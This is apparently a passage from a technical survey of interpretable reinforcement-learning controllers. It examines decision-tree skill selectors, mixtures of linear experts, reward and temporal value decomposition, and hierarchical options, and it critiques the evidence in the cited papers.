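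The paper's fairest comparison between a tree and a network replaces the neural selector with a soft tree and keeps the table. This made little difference in the kettle task, lowered the CALVIN result by 0.2 subtasks and improved results in the other two tasks.

Copying the soft tree into a hard one then raised the CALVIN score from 1.90 to 2.42, which is surprising for a copy. The copying may have removed some noise, because the soft tree draws skills at random from the leaf's probabilities during training, while the hard tree always picks the same skill in the same state. The smaller spread in scores fits this explanation.

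Filtering raised the CALVIN score again, from 2.42 to 3.00. But imitating only successful episodes could improve many kinds of policy, and SPiRL wasn't trained this way. Without filtering, the hard tree trails SPiRL on three of the four tasks, though only by 0.02 subtasks in the kettle task. Wen and colleagues did fit ordinary trees to SPiRL episodes, and filtering those episodes raised the trees' score on CALVIN from 1.02 to 1.49 but lowered it in the kettle task from 2.11 to 1.32. Without a comparison to a neural selector trained on its own filtered episodes, SkillTree's lead on CALVIN is not evidence that trees choose better than networks.

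### Finding out what a skill does

A tree that ends in "skill 5" explains little until someone knows what skill 5 does. To find out what each of 16 skills did, Wen and colleagues made the agent use only that skill in every state and recorded how often it completed each of the kitchen's seven subtasks. The skills had different specialities, but a skill didn't always correspond to a single subtask. In a successful episode that they plotted, the agent often chose the same skill several times in a row while working on one subtask.

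This test is better than guessing a skill's purpose from when the agent uses it, because it measures the effect of changing the agent. But its results depend on the starting state. A skill that moves a kettle once the gripper is holding it could look useless if the arm starts with an empty gripper. A stricter test would start from states in which the tree chooses the skill, substitute each of the other skills, and compare the results. The labels also have to come from the finished agent, because SkillTree keeps adjusting the vectors in the skill table while the tree learns.

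Qiao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Skills*. They trained four ten-step skills for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and replayed each one from several starting points. The same skill could produce completely different behaviour depending on where the robot stood. One skill could take the robot to the goal from one starting point, although replaying a single skill seldom got it there. The researchers present the distinct paths as evidence that discrete skills are interpretable. The results are at least as strong as evidence against this, since the label "turn left" would be wrong for a skill that turns left in one corridor and right in the next.

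Their results show why a short list of skills can be misleading. With 32 numbers in each skill vector, the robot reached the goal in about 85 percent of episodes with four or eight skills, in 63 percent with 16, and never with 32. With 128 numbers per vector, it succeeded in 76 to 83 percent of episodes, regardless of the number of skills. Four skills can therefore be enough for a large maze, but choosing among them provides only two bits of information every ten steps, so the decoder has to supply the rest of the robot's behaviour.

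Pertsch and colleagues had encountered the same problem while studying performance. Their standard decoder turns a skill into a fixed sequence of actions without using the state. When they gave it the state at the start of the skill as input, the same skill could produce different actions in different states, and learning sometimes became less stable. SkillTree's decoder uses the state at every step, so the arm can correct itself during a skill, but the skill's number is less closely tied to a particular movement.

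One remedy is to define skills by their results. Kilic, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the encoder so that a skill's number, together with the current state, predicts where the robot will be when the skill ends:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert x_{t+L} - \psi(k, s_t) \rVert^2$$

Here L is the skill's length, ψ is the predicting network, and x contains only the features that matter for the task, such as position, and leaves out joint angles and speeds. Different leg movements that take the robot to the same place can therefore count as one skill. In a maze with a simulated humanoid, each skill came to correspond to a direction of travel, much as the two control numbers in Guttenberg and colleagues' work corresponded to a destination. A skill's outcome still depends on the state, but the network can predict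 it before the robot moves. Kilic and colleagues use a neural network to choose among the skills, so nobody has yet shown how well a small tree would choose among them.

### The part the tree doesn't explain

The tree explains which skill the arm used and when, but not how the arm grasped the kettle or why it knocked the kettle over. Those depend on the decoder, which produces all 2,520 control values in an episode. The tree's 28 choices among 16 skills carry at most four bits each, or 112 bits in total. The preprint of *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) listed the opaque decoder as a limitation. The published version omits that sentence, although the decoder is still a neural network.

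If the arm went for the light before the kettle, the tree shows which comparison led to that choice. The tree doesn't help explain why the arm went for the kettle and missed, which would require low-level controllers that are themselves readable.

SkillTree also needs many recorded demonstrations. The CALVIN task used 1,239 and the office task 2,331. The recordings don't have to show the whole task, but the agent had more trouble when demonstrators had rarely moved from one required subtask to the next, as in the cabinet task. Poor recordings also hurt performance. Pertsch and colleagues' agent stacked 3.5 blocks on average after learning skills from good data, 2.0 when half the data came from random actions, and 1.0 when three quarters did.

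### Trees that work from camera images

The published paper names image inputs as another limitation. Each test in the tree checks a single input, which is meaningful for a kettle's position but not for one pixel. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a layer of named concepts between the camera and the tree. A network turns each image into values between 0 and 1 for statements such as "bread inside microwave" or "fridge door open", and the tree tests those values. A language model proposed the concepts, the researchers pruned the list by hand, and a vision-language model labelled the training images.

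The designers started by choosing a library of named skills, such as open, close, move and pour, and trained a separate controller for each. The tree learns by copying an expert's choices rather than from reward. The researchers tested it on a real robot arm and measured how far through a task it got before its first wrong choice. The table compares the tree with a linear classifier that uses the same concepts and with a vision-language model that picks the skill directly. All three also receive information from the previous step.

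| Task | Vision-language model | Linear classifier | Tree | Average tests per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 43% | 100% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Heating bread | 68% | 80% | 85% | 3.8 |
| Preparing iced cola | 20% | 87% | 95% | 4.1 |
| Brewing coffee | 5% | 18% | 37% | 5.8 |

On most of these tasks, a person can read three or four plain statements and see why the robot chose its next move. The tree for the coffee task is harder to follow, with about 55 tests, and its score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs. Without memory of the previous step, the score on the bread task falls from 85 to 36 percent, because the same scene can call for different skills depending on what the robot has just done.

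Named concepts also make some mistakes easy to locate. In one case the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting that one value to 1 corrected the choice. This doesn't fix the network, which will make the same error on the next similar image.

The example also shows that the tree's tests don't quite mean what their names suggest. A value of 0.555 would normally count as a yes, and in the fruit task the threshold for "cabinet door open" was only 0.29. Training can widen this gap because it adjusts the concept values to predict the expert's skill as well as to match the labels. On the coffee task, raising the weight on skill prediction from 0 to 1 improved the score from 44 to 80 percent, with trees of up to ten levels. Wen and colleagues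 warn that too high a weight can distort the concepts on easier tasks. A value called "cup empty" may then partly encode "time to pour", and a person reading the tree couldn't tell.

An even simpler selector is a fixed script. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) learns kitchen skills of varying length from 71 demonstrations and trains a network to predict when each skill is finished. The network was right to within four steps 93.7 percent of the time. The robot then runs the skills in a set order for each task, so the plan for an episode can be as short as "microwave, kettle, switch, cabinet". This is closer to how people describe the job than 28 ten-step choices are. However, the order comes partly from the method, which forces all demonstrations of a task into one sequence. The skills also reproduced the demonstrators'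 movements less accurately than a single network without skills (an average error of 6.9 against 2.1). And a script can't respond to surprises. If the kettle slips, a tree that reads the kettle's position can send the arm back for it, while the script moves on to the light switch as soon as the network predicts that the kettle skill is finished.

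## Can a controller be built from a few linear rules?

A person can read SkillTree's choices, but a neural network still turns each skill into motion. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) has no neural network in its finished controller. It uses eight linear rules, called experts, that each turn measurements of the body directly into torques. At every step, a linear router picks the expert that acts. The whole controller fits in a few tables of weights. Single linear policies often lose performance on walking and running, and using several is meant to reduce that loss.

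### Eight experts and a router

Let s be the list of measurements. Expert m computes θ_m s, where θ_m has one row of weights per torque. The router computes a score Θ_m s for each expert, and the expert with the highest score sets the action a:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \Theta_m s, \qquad a = \theta_{m^*}\, s$$

The controller for the two-legged walker takes 17 measurements and sets six torques. The paper's parameter counts fit these formulas only if every rule has a constant offset and every expert has a second set of weights for the random noise added to its actions during training. Without the noise weights, the finished controller has 1,008 weights and uses 252 of them for each decision.

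SAC trains the router and the experts together, using an ordinary neural critic that the finished controller doesn't need. One expert may do slightly better early on, get all the practice and leave the others useless. Two penalties discourage this. For a batch of states s_k, an expert's importance is its total share of the router's preference. Its load is the expected number of states in which it would win after a fresh draw of noise:

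$$\mathrm{Imp}_m = \sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(\Theta s_k)_m, \qquad \mathrm{Load}_m = \sum_k P\big(\Theta_m s_k + \epsilon \ge \tau(s_k)\big)$$

Here τ is the highest score in that state and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1/8. (The paper prints the experts' outputs where the router's scores belong, presumably by mistake, since an expert's output is a list of torques.) Both penalties have the same form:

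$$f = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation across experts}}{\text{mean across experts}}\right)^2$$

If two experts had loads of 90 and 10, the mean would be 50, the standard deviation 40 and the penalty 0.32. If the loads were equal, the penalty would be zero. Training adds both penalties with a weight of 0.1.

The penalties make the experts harder to interpret. They push the router to use all eight equally, even if the task needs only three, so an expert may not correspond to a distinct part of the movement. With three experts, the agent scored 3,921 on the walker and 3,217 on the ant, which is 93 and 99 percent of its scores with eight. On the hopper, however, its score rose from 2,358 with three experts to 2,816 with eight and 3,329 with 32.

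The router is also harder to read than its formula suggests, because Expert 1 acts only when its score is higher than all seven others. Vincze and colleagues therefore fitted eight small decision trees to the router's choices, one for each expert. Each tree outputs yes or no after at most three tests. The trees are a post-hoc explanation, since the router still selects the expert, and the paper doesn't report how often they match its choices. In a given state, two trees may both output yes, or all eight may output no. The trees were also trained on states from the agent's poor early attempts, so they partly describe situations that the finished agent never reaches.

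### Scores against large and small networks

The table compares SMoSE with three neural networks that Vincze and colleagues trained with SAC for the same number of steps, one million. One is the standard large network, another has about as many weights as SMoSE has in total, and the smallest has about as many as SMoSE uses for one decision. Each score is the average of ten trained controllers, each run for 100 episodes.

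| Task | SMoSE | Large network | Same total size | Same size per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,224 | 4,358 | 4,021 | 2,967 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,636 | 3,224 | 3,076 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 5,255 | 4,894 | 4,163 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,310 | 11,810 | 8,992 | 7,214 |
| Reacher (arm) | −5.49 | −3.75 | −4.02 | −4.82 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 69 | 72 | 59 |

SMoSE roughly matches the large network on the walker and the hopper, where the difference is much smaller than the reported spreads. On the ant and the half-cheetah, it reaches 62 percent of the large network's score. It closes only about half of the gap there between the fixed rhythms described earlier and the large network, though the rhythms' scores come from a different experiment. Three of the ten training runs on the ant went badly and lowered the average.

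The smaller networks are a more informative comparison. The smallest beats SMoSE on four of the six tasks and the middle one beats it on five, so SMoSE's losses can't come only from having few weights.

Comparing controllers of matched size controls for storage and, roughly, for the arithmetic behind each decision, but not for flexibility. The parameter counts suggest that the walker's smallest network has a single layer of 12 neurons. If each neuron is either off or passes on a weighted sum, as is usual, the on-off patterns can produce up to 2¹², or 4,096, different linear rules, whereas SMoSE has eight. The tuning was also unequal and should have favoured SMoSE, because the researchers tuned its number of experts and penalty weight but left the networks at standard settings. The case for SMoSE over a tiny network therefore depends on whether people can read its rules.

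The swimmer result is a poor guide to what linear rules can do. Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024), in *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, evolved small readable programs that scored about 280 on it (a figure Vincze and colleagues read off a plot), six times as much as SMoSE. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) attributes such gaps to the discount factor γ, which most researchers, including Vincze and colleagues, set to 0.99. Over a 1,000-step episode, this gives the last reward about 0.00004 of the weight of the first, so an agent earns more discounted reward by throwing its tail forward for a burst of speed and then staying stuck than by swimming steadily. With γ at 0.9999, SAC and three other algorithms scored over 300. Evolutionary methods avoid the problem because they usually optimise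 the undiscounted total. A single linear policy scored 366 in the 2017 experiments, so eight linear rules are surely enough to swim. The evolved programs scored only about 1,100 on the walker and the hopper.

### From weights to a sentence

In the Reacher task, a flat arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. The agent has 11 measurements, but nearly all the large weights fall on four of them: the target's coordinates, x_T and y_T, and the differences Δx and Δy (fingertip minus target). With only those terms, Expert 8's router score S₈ and its torques on the shoulder and elbow are

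$$S_8 \approx -2.6\,y_T + 10.3\,\Delta_y, \qquad \tau_1 \approx 3.6\,x_T - 2.2\,\Delta_x, \qquad \tau_2 \approx 4.4\,\Delta_y$$

Suppose the target is at (0.10, −0.05) and the fingertip is at (0.05, 0.10), so Δx is −0.05 and Δy is 0.15. Expert 8 has the highest score, 1.68, followed by Expert 2 with 1.42, so Expert 8 acts, applying a torque of 0.47 to the shoulder and 0.66 to the elbow. When the fingertip is well above the target, the arm applies an anticlockwise torque to the elbow in proportion to the difference in height, and an anticlockwise torque to the shoulder that increases the further right the target is. This is an improvement over SkillTree's neural decoder because the rule shows where the elbow torque of 0.66 came from, exactly except for the small terms left out.

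Vincze and colleagues go further and read the elbow torque as moving the arm away from the target. The weights don't show that. Turning the elbow by a small angle dθ₂ changes the fingertip's height by

$$dy_f = (x_f - x_e)\, d\theta_2$$

where x_f and x_e are the horizontal positions of the fingertip and the elbow. An anticlockwise turn raises the fingertip if it is to the right of the elbow and lowers it if it is to the left. The arm in the example can reach the same point with its elbow on either side, so the same torque takes the fingertip away from the target in one pose and towards it in the other.

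The same doubt applies to Expert 3. Most of its terms seem to push the arm away from the target, and the researchers suggest that this "likely builds momentum" for other experts to use. They may be right, but the router may instead pick Expert 3 in poses where those torques bring the fingertip closer, in which case there is no movement away from the target to explain. They could check by recording the fingertip's distance to the target during and just after Expert 3's turns, and by swapping in other experts, as in the stricter test suggested for SkillTree's skills.

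It is easy to think of a purpose for a rule, even if the rule is wrong. In the paper's formula for Expert 2, the elbow terms are +3.0Δx and −3.4Δy, but in its diagram of the weights the signs are reversed (−3.0 and +3.4). The researchers explain the formula's sign on Δx as a way of balancing the fingertip by moving both joints. If the diagram is correct, they have explained a rule that the agent doesn't have.

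The shortened scores can also give a false picture of when an expert acts. These are the printed scores of three experts:

$$S_1 \approx 2.7\,y_T - 5.6\,\Delta_y, \qquad S_2 \approx -3.5\,y_T + 8.3\,\Delta_y, \qquad S_7 \approx -2.5\,y_T + 6.4\,\Delta_y$$

Expert 7's score is a weighted average of the scores of Experts 1, 2 and 8, with weights of about 15, 77 and 8 percent. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so Expert 7 would never act under these formulas. Either it is idle, or the small weights left out of the summary determine when it acts.

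Small weights could easily matter that much. Position differences in this task never exceed about 0.4, while the cosine of a joint angle can be 1. An omitted weight of 1 on a cosine can therefore contribute as much as a printed weight of 2.5 on a position difference of 0.4. Multiplying each weight by the typical size of its input is a better way to judge whether it can be dropped.

Ignoring an input's range leads to a similar mistake with the walking bodies. Vincze and colleagues say that one of the walker's experts and one of the hopper's are likely to act when the torso's height is negative. Unless they rescaled the inputs, the height can't be negative, because the simulation ends the episode long before the torso reaches the ground. The height stays within a narrow range while the body is upright, so the height term mostly adds a constant to the expert's score.

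### Other ways to choose a rule

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, made the rules even simpler. Each of their experts is one fixed action, a_i, attached to a prototype, s_i, which is a state that the agent has actually visited. The agent blends the actions according to how close the present state is to each prototype:

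$$w_i = c_i\, e^{-\tau \lVert s - s_i \rVert^2}, \qquad a = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

Here c_i is a learned weight and τ is a constant that sets how quickly a prototype's influence fades. The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of zero, which takes over in unfamiliar states. If two prototypes have w values of 3 and 1, they get 60 and 20 percent of the blend, and the default gets the other 20.

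With ten prototypes, the agent learned a gait on three of four simulated bodies. On the fourth, the walker, it learned only to keep its balance, even with 40 prototypes. With the largest number of prototypes tried on each task, it scored higher than PPO-trained neural networks on five of seven tasks, and higher than networks trained with TRPO, a related algorithm, on two. With few enough prototypes for people to inspect easily, it scored lower than both kinds of network on every task.

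To find out what a prototype did, Akrour and colleagues placed the body in the prototype's state and ran the attached action for five steps. In the hopper, one prototype pushes off, one rotates the ankle and one handles the landing, in a repeating cycle. Like the test of SkillTree's skills, running the action gives better evidence of what a prototype does than reading the weights. Only these three of the ten prototypes mattered much, but an agent that started training with only three never learned to hop.

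They also tested whether the prototypes had to be real states. On every body, at least one of two versions whose prototypes training could adjust freely scored higher than the original, provided training kept exploring for long enough. But some prototypes became impossible postures, with parts of the body passing through each other, and the researchers could no longer relate them to the gait. The formula was the same in both cases, so a readable formula isn't enough to make a controller understandable.

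The comparison in which Vincze and colleagues report that SMoSE outperforms this method is unsound. Akrour and colleagues used PyBullet, a simulator whose bodies are heavier than those in MuJoCo, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale. Vincze and colleagues also list the 40-prototype agent at exactly 2,210.5 ± 175.5 on both the ant and the half-cheetah. They read these figures off plotted curves, and two separate curves are very unlikely to agree so closely. The same table repeats the walker's parameter counts in SMoSE's Reacher row, so the matching scores are most likely a copying error. Akrour and colleagues show the two results only as curves, so their text doesn't show which figure is wrong.

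Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, kept the linear rules but used a neural network to choose among them. On the DeepMind Control Suite, their agent, the HyperCombinator, averaged 0.81 with eight rules and 0.85 with 64, while SAC averaged 0.87. With eight rules, it came within 3 percent of SAC on 57 percent of the tasks. Eight linear rules are evidently enough for many movement tasks if the selector is flexible enough. SMoSE lost more performance, which suggests that choosing among the rules is the hard part, although the two papers used different tasks.

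The selector has three layers of 1,024 neurons and over two million weights. It could do much of the controlling itself by switching quickly between rules, as a bang-bang controller does a lot with two commands per joint. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that their agent's actions can't be fully explained, because nobody can tell why the selector chose a given rule.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller in which a hard decision tree chooses a leaf, and each leaf holds a linear rule that uses only a few inputs. Some earlier methods trained a soft tree and then converted it to a hard one by keeping only the largest weight in each node. If a node gave speed a weight of 0.6 and distance 0.5, the conversion dropped distance, so people read a different agent from the one that was trained. Paleja and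 colleagues build the conversion into training, so the agent that earns the reward is already the readable tree.

The designer decides how many inputs each leaf may use. According to *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), an earlier paper on the same trees, the number can range from none, which makes the leaf a fixed action, to all of them. Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on six tasks, four of which involved driving. The trees matched or beat the alternatives, by up to 33 percent in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. People in a small study also rated them more interpretable. In one version of the lunar lander, each leaf sets each engine control from a single input. But driving and landing involve far fewer controls than walking, so these results don't show that such a small tree could control an ant.

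### Why readable rules don't add up to readable behaviour

A rule's effect depends on which rules act before and after it, so rules that look safe when read separately can be unsafe together. Suppose two numbers, (a, b), describe how far a body is from its desired posture. Rule 1 changes this error to (0, 2a), and rule 2 changes it to (2b, 0). Either rule alone removes any error within two steps. But if a router picks rule 1 when a is larger and rule 2 when b is larger, an error of (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps doubling.

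Rules that fail on their own can also combine into a good controller. Suppose a controller must reduce two errors, a and b. One rule doubles a and cuts b to a tenth, and another does the reverse. Either rule alone makes one error grow without limit, but alternating them shrinks both errors to a fifth of their size every two steps. An expert that seems to move an arm away from its target may therefore be useful even if it doesn't build momentum.

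In these examples the rules include the body's response, but SMoSE's tables of weights give only the torques. They don't show how the body's mass, speed and contact with the ground determine the next state, which then determines the next expert.

A better description might record which rule acted when, as was done for the HyperCombinator. In a maze, its four-legged robot alternated between sub-policies 0 and 1 to walk straight and between 2 and 3 to turn, so neither 0 nor 1 can be labelled "walk straight" on its own. On the half-cheetah, the agent used one rule for several steps, switched to another and repeated the cycle. A similar record for SMoSE would show whether an expert acts for one step at a time or for fifty. The published account includes no usage rates, and the experts' roles in it are inferred from their weights.

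Readable rules make some guarantees easier to prove. Paleja and colleagues show that the time needed to verify their trees grows only linearly with their size. An engineer could use this kind of verification to check that a car's controller never outputs more than a certain steering angle over a given range of inputs. Proving that the car stays in its lane would also require a model of the car and the road.

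## Do goals and values attached to parts of an agent explain its choices?

In SMoSE, people assign roles to the experts only after training, by reading the weights and guessing what each expert is for. A designer can instead choose a part's meaning before training. A high-level part can set goals, such as a position to reach, and a low-level part can be rewarded for pursuing them. Or the critic can have several outputs, each predicting one kind of reward or the reward from one future period. In either case, the trained part may not do what the designer intended.

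### Splitting a value by kind of reward

Many reward functions are sums. A delivery robot might earn points for progress and lose them for energy use and collisions, while an ordinary critic predicts only the total. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, trained a separate Q-function for each kind of reward c. The parts add up to the ordinary Q-value, and their differences show what favours one action over another:

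$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose the robot can drive through a narrow gap or go round the outside.

| Action | Progress | Energy | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap | 9 | −2 | −3 | 4 |
| Round the outside | 4 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference (Δ) | +5 | +1 | −2.5 | +3.5 |

Taking the gap is worse than going round only on collisions, by 2.5. Juozapaitis and colleagues' "minimal sufficient explanation" lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set is progress alone, with an advantage of 5. The robot would still take the gap without the energy saving, but would go round without the progress advantage. If the progress advantage were 2, the explanation would have to include energy too.

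The parts are only useful if each one predicts what will happen under the agent's real policy. HRA, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, trains each part as if the agent would go on to maximise that one kind of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues' method first finds the next action with the highest total, and then moves every part towards a target based on that same action:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

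Each part provably converges to the correct value for the optimal policy when the agent stores its values in a table. In a grid world small enough to compute the true values, the method's trained approximations of the parts were almost exactly right, while HRA's were far off. In the cell below the treasure, the HRA agent kept steering into a wall. Its gold component predicted that the agent could still fetch some gold if it stayed, and its treasure component predicted that it could still collect the treasure, but no single policy would have earned both rewards as predicted.

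The split also exposed a problem in a lunar landing task with eight components. Near the landing pad, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on the rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad, which the designers had added only to guide learning. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered. The agent landed well, so its score wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Splitting the critic doesn't seem to reduce performance much. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that a highway-driving agent learned about as well with HRA as without any decomposition. But HRA's errors in the grid world show that the components can be wrong even when the agent scores well.

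These agents chose among discrete actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, the family commonly used for continuous control. In such an agent, the actor picks the action, so the critic's components explain the choice only as far as the actor has learned to follow the critic. Continuous actions also come with no list of alternatives, so a person has to supply a second action for comparison. For Lek's investor, the obvious alternative is keeping the current portfolio, but the reward has only one component, so it can't be split.

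### The same state under different goals

A Q-value estimates the total future reward that follows an action, so its components are hard to interpret without knowing the agent's current goal. *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) combines decomposed Q-values with a hierarchical controller whose goals provide that context.

The simulated robot has to visit two places in a 12-metre square arena while avoiding an obstacle. The high-level controller picks one of 121 points on a grid as the next goal. The low-level controller receives that goal as an extra input and moves in steps of 0.25 metres north, south, east or west. Its critic has two parts, one for closeness to the goal and one for the obstacle.

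An agent without goals, placed midway between the two targets, slightly preferred east and predicted almost no obstacle penalty. An observer couldn't tell whether the agent would continue east, away from the obstacle, or turn back towards it after one step.

Rietz and colleagues then kept the hierarchical agent in one position and changed only the goal. When the obstacle lay between the robot and the goal, the robot chose south, and the obstacle component explained the choice. When the goal was on the other side, the robot chose east, and the navigation component determined the choice. The predicted obstacle penalty for a step east was ten times as large in the first case, although the step led to the same place. The difference came from what the robot would do after that step, which can be seen from its goal.

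Both agents reached a 100 percent success rate, so the hierarchy did not visibly hurt performance on this easy task. However, the researchers had to design the goals and an additional reward function by hand. The high-level controller also learned to pick goals that the robot could reach in ten steps, or about 2.5 metres, so each goal shows only a short stretch of the route.

The evidence is a few worked examples with discrete actions, and Rietz and colleagues left a user study to later work. They also found a problem that affects any explanation based on values. The obstacle values of six sample states kept changing drastically long after the agent was succeeding almost every time. The explanation for the same move could therefore differ between two equally successful versions of the agent saved at different times.

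### When the agent expects its reward

Values also hide timing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look like nearly the same prospect. Their method replaces the single output with one output for each of the next N steps and a last one for everything later:

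$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}[\gamma^h r_{t+h}] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=N}^{\infty} \gamma^h r_{t+h}\Big]$$

For the drone, flying down gives (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) and flying up gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26). Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner. To train the outputs, the method discounts the next state's predictions and shifts them one step later, since a reward five steps away now should be four steps away after the next move.

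Towers and colleagues converted trained DQN agents for three Atari games, and the converted agents scored 399 against the originals' 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms Pacman. These scores come from one training run per game, and the converted agents had extra training, so they show only that the conversion did no obvious harm. The conversion also slowed training by about 10 percent.

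In a submarine game, the method compared firing now with waiting. Firing brought the reward slightly sooner, and the predictions then became the same, so the choice affected only when the reward came. The researchers checked that the outputs added up to roughly the original Q-values, but they judged the predicted timing against their own understanding of the games.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) checked the individual predictions. Their method can also predict the probability of an event at each future step. They applied it to a simulated taxi that burns fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later.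 These predictions show that the taxi's policy changes between 9 and 10 units of fuel, which a single Q-value would not show.

The researchers compared the predictions with exact probabilities for the states visited in 10,000 episodes. The typical error was about two percentage points. The largest errors were between 12 and 28 points for the actions the taxi chose, and up to 78 points for those it didn't. Answering "why south and not east?" requires the predictions for the rejected action, where the worst errors occur.

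A list of separate probabilities also doesn't show which events tend to happen together. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast includes both an early drop-off and a visit to the petrol station. These mostly happen in different futures, because the taxi refuels only if early traffic has used up its spare fuel.

Splitting the reward by time wouldn't help the investor much, because the whole reward comes in the last year. Predicting events could help more. For each future year, the agent could report the chance that the fund will be above $400,000 if it changes the portfolio now and if it keeps it. Ruggeri and colleagues left continuous problems to future work, but Lek's simulated markets would allow such forecasts.

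### Labels on moving robots

Two robot studies from 2026 apply labels to agents with continuous actions. In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (Qin and Zhao, 2026), the label is a behaviour mode, a pair of numbers for safety and efficiency. A network computes the mode from laser measurements, and a low-level policy uses it to help choose the robot's movement. Fixed fuzzy rules, in which a statement can be partly true, turn the mode into weights on five parts of the training reward: speed, turning, progress, heading and closeness to obstacles.

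The mode network could raise the weighted reward without improving the agent's behavior, simply by reducing the weights on penalties. To prevent this, Qin and Zhao first freeze the mode network and train the rest on the weighted reward, then freeze the rest and train the mode network on the task reward alone, which the mode can't reweight.

After learning four environments in sequence, the robot succeeded in 89 to 100 percent of trials in each, compared with 42 to 80 percent for three other agents, averaged over five runs. The robot also had a fuzzy critic, guidance from an existing controller and a memory of earlier tasks. Qin and Zhao didn't test the robot without the mode layer, so it's unknown whether the label itself lowers performance.

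The evidence that the mode's labels describe the robot's behaviour comes from example journeys. In one, the mode began balanced, at 0.46 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency, and safety rose to 0.76 when the robot approached obstacles near its target. A person would expect that change, but the low-level policy also receives the compressed laser data directly, so it could slow down near obstacles because of those data, without using the mode at all. The reward weights are linked even less directly to the robot's actions, since they affect training but play no part in choosing a movement afterwards.

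A further experiment shows how easily a mode can be judged by expectations instead of evidence. In a narrow corridor, a robot that imitated the existing controller throughout training succeeded about as often as one that stopped imitating it closely after the first fifth. The first robot's mode always favoured safety, while the second's moved towards efficiency. Qin and Zhao consider the second robot's mode more suitable for a corridor, but "safety" was an accurate label for the first robot if it did drive cautiously.

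In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) added labels after training, so their method doesn't change the agent or its performance. They recorded 5,000 steps of a half-cheetah agent trained with TD3, whose average return was 9,668. They then grouped similar body states so that the next group was as predictable as possible from the current one. This produced ten phases, such as front-foot contact and take-off.

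Nine phases each had one usual successor. After phase 5, the take-off phase, the body returned to the start of the cycle 51 percent of the time and went through a longer sequence with an extra landing 45 percent of the time. The body's rotation speed influenced the torques more strongly before the longer sequence. An analysis that averaged over the whole run would probably have missed this difference.

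However, the phases are very short. According to the study's transition counts, the body stayed in the same phase for a second step only about 5 percent of the time, so the ten phases are close to a step-by-step list of one stride. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that their half-cheetah almost never repeated an action.

Yasui and colleagues explain the network's torques within each phase using a simple additive model. These models accounted for 61 to 90 percent of the variation, with the lowest figure at front-foot contact. Yasui and colleagues argue that a model can identify the important inputs without reproducing every torque. That may be right, but they inferred the branching rule by sorting steps by what happened next, which doesn't show that rotation speed causes the branch. They could test this by altering the speed slightly during take-off and seeing whether the next phase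 changes.

### When learned parts lose their meaning

Designers chose the goals and modes above, but training can also create an agent's parts. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) introduced a method that learns options, including the rule for when each one stops, directly from reward. In a small four-room world, the agent recovered faster than agents without options after the goal moved.

Options learned this way often collapse. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes two forms of collapse, in which either every option lasts a single step or the agent uses one option throughout. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) shows the second form on a map that colours the agent's path by option. A collapsed agent's path has one colour instead of three. *Diversity-Enriched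 Option-Critic* (2020) adds a third form, in which several options become nearly identical.

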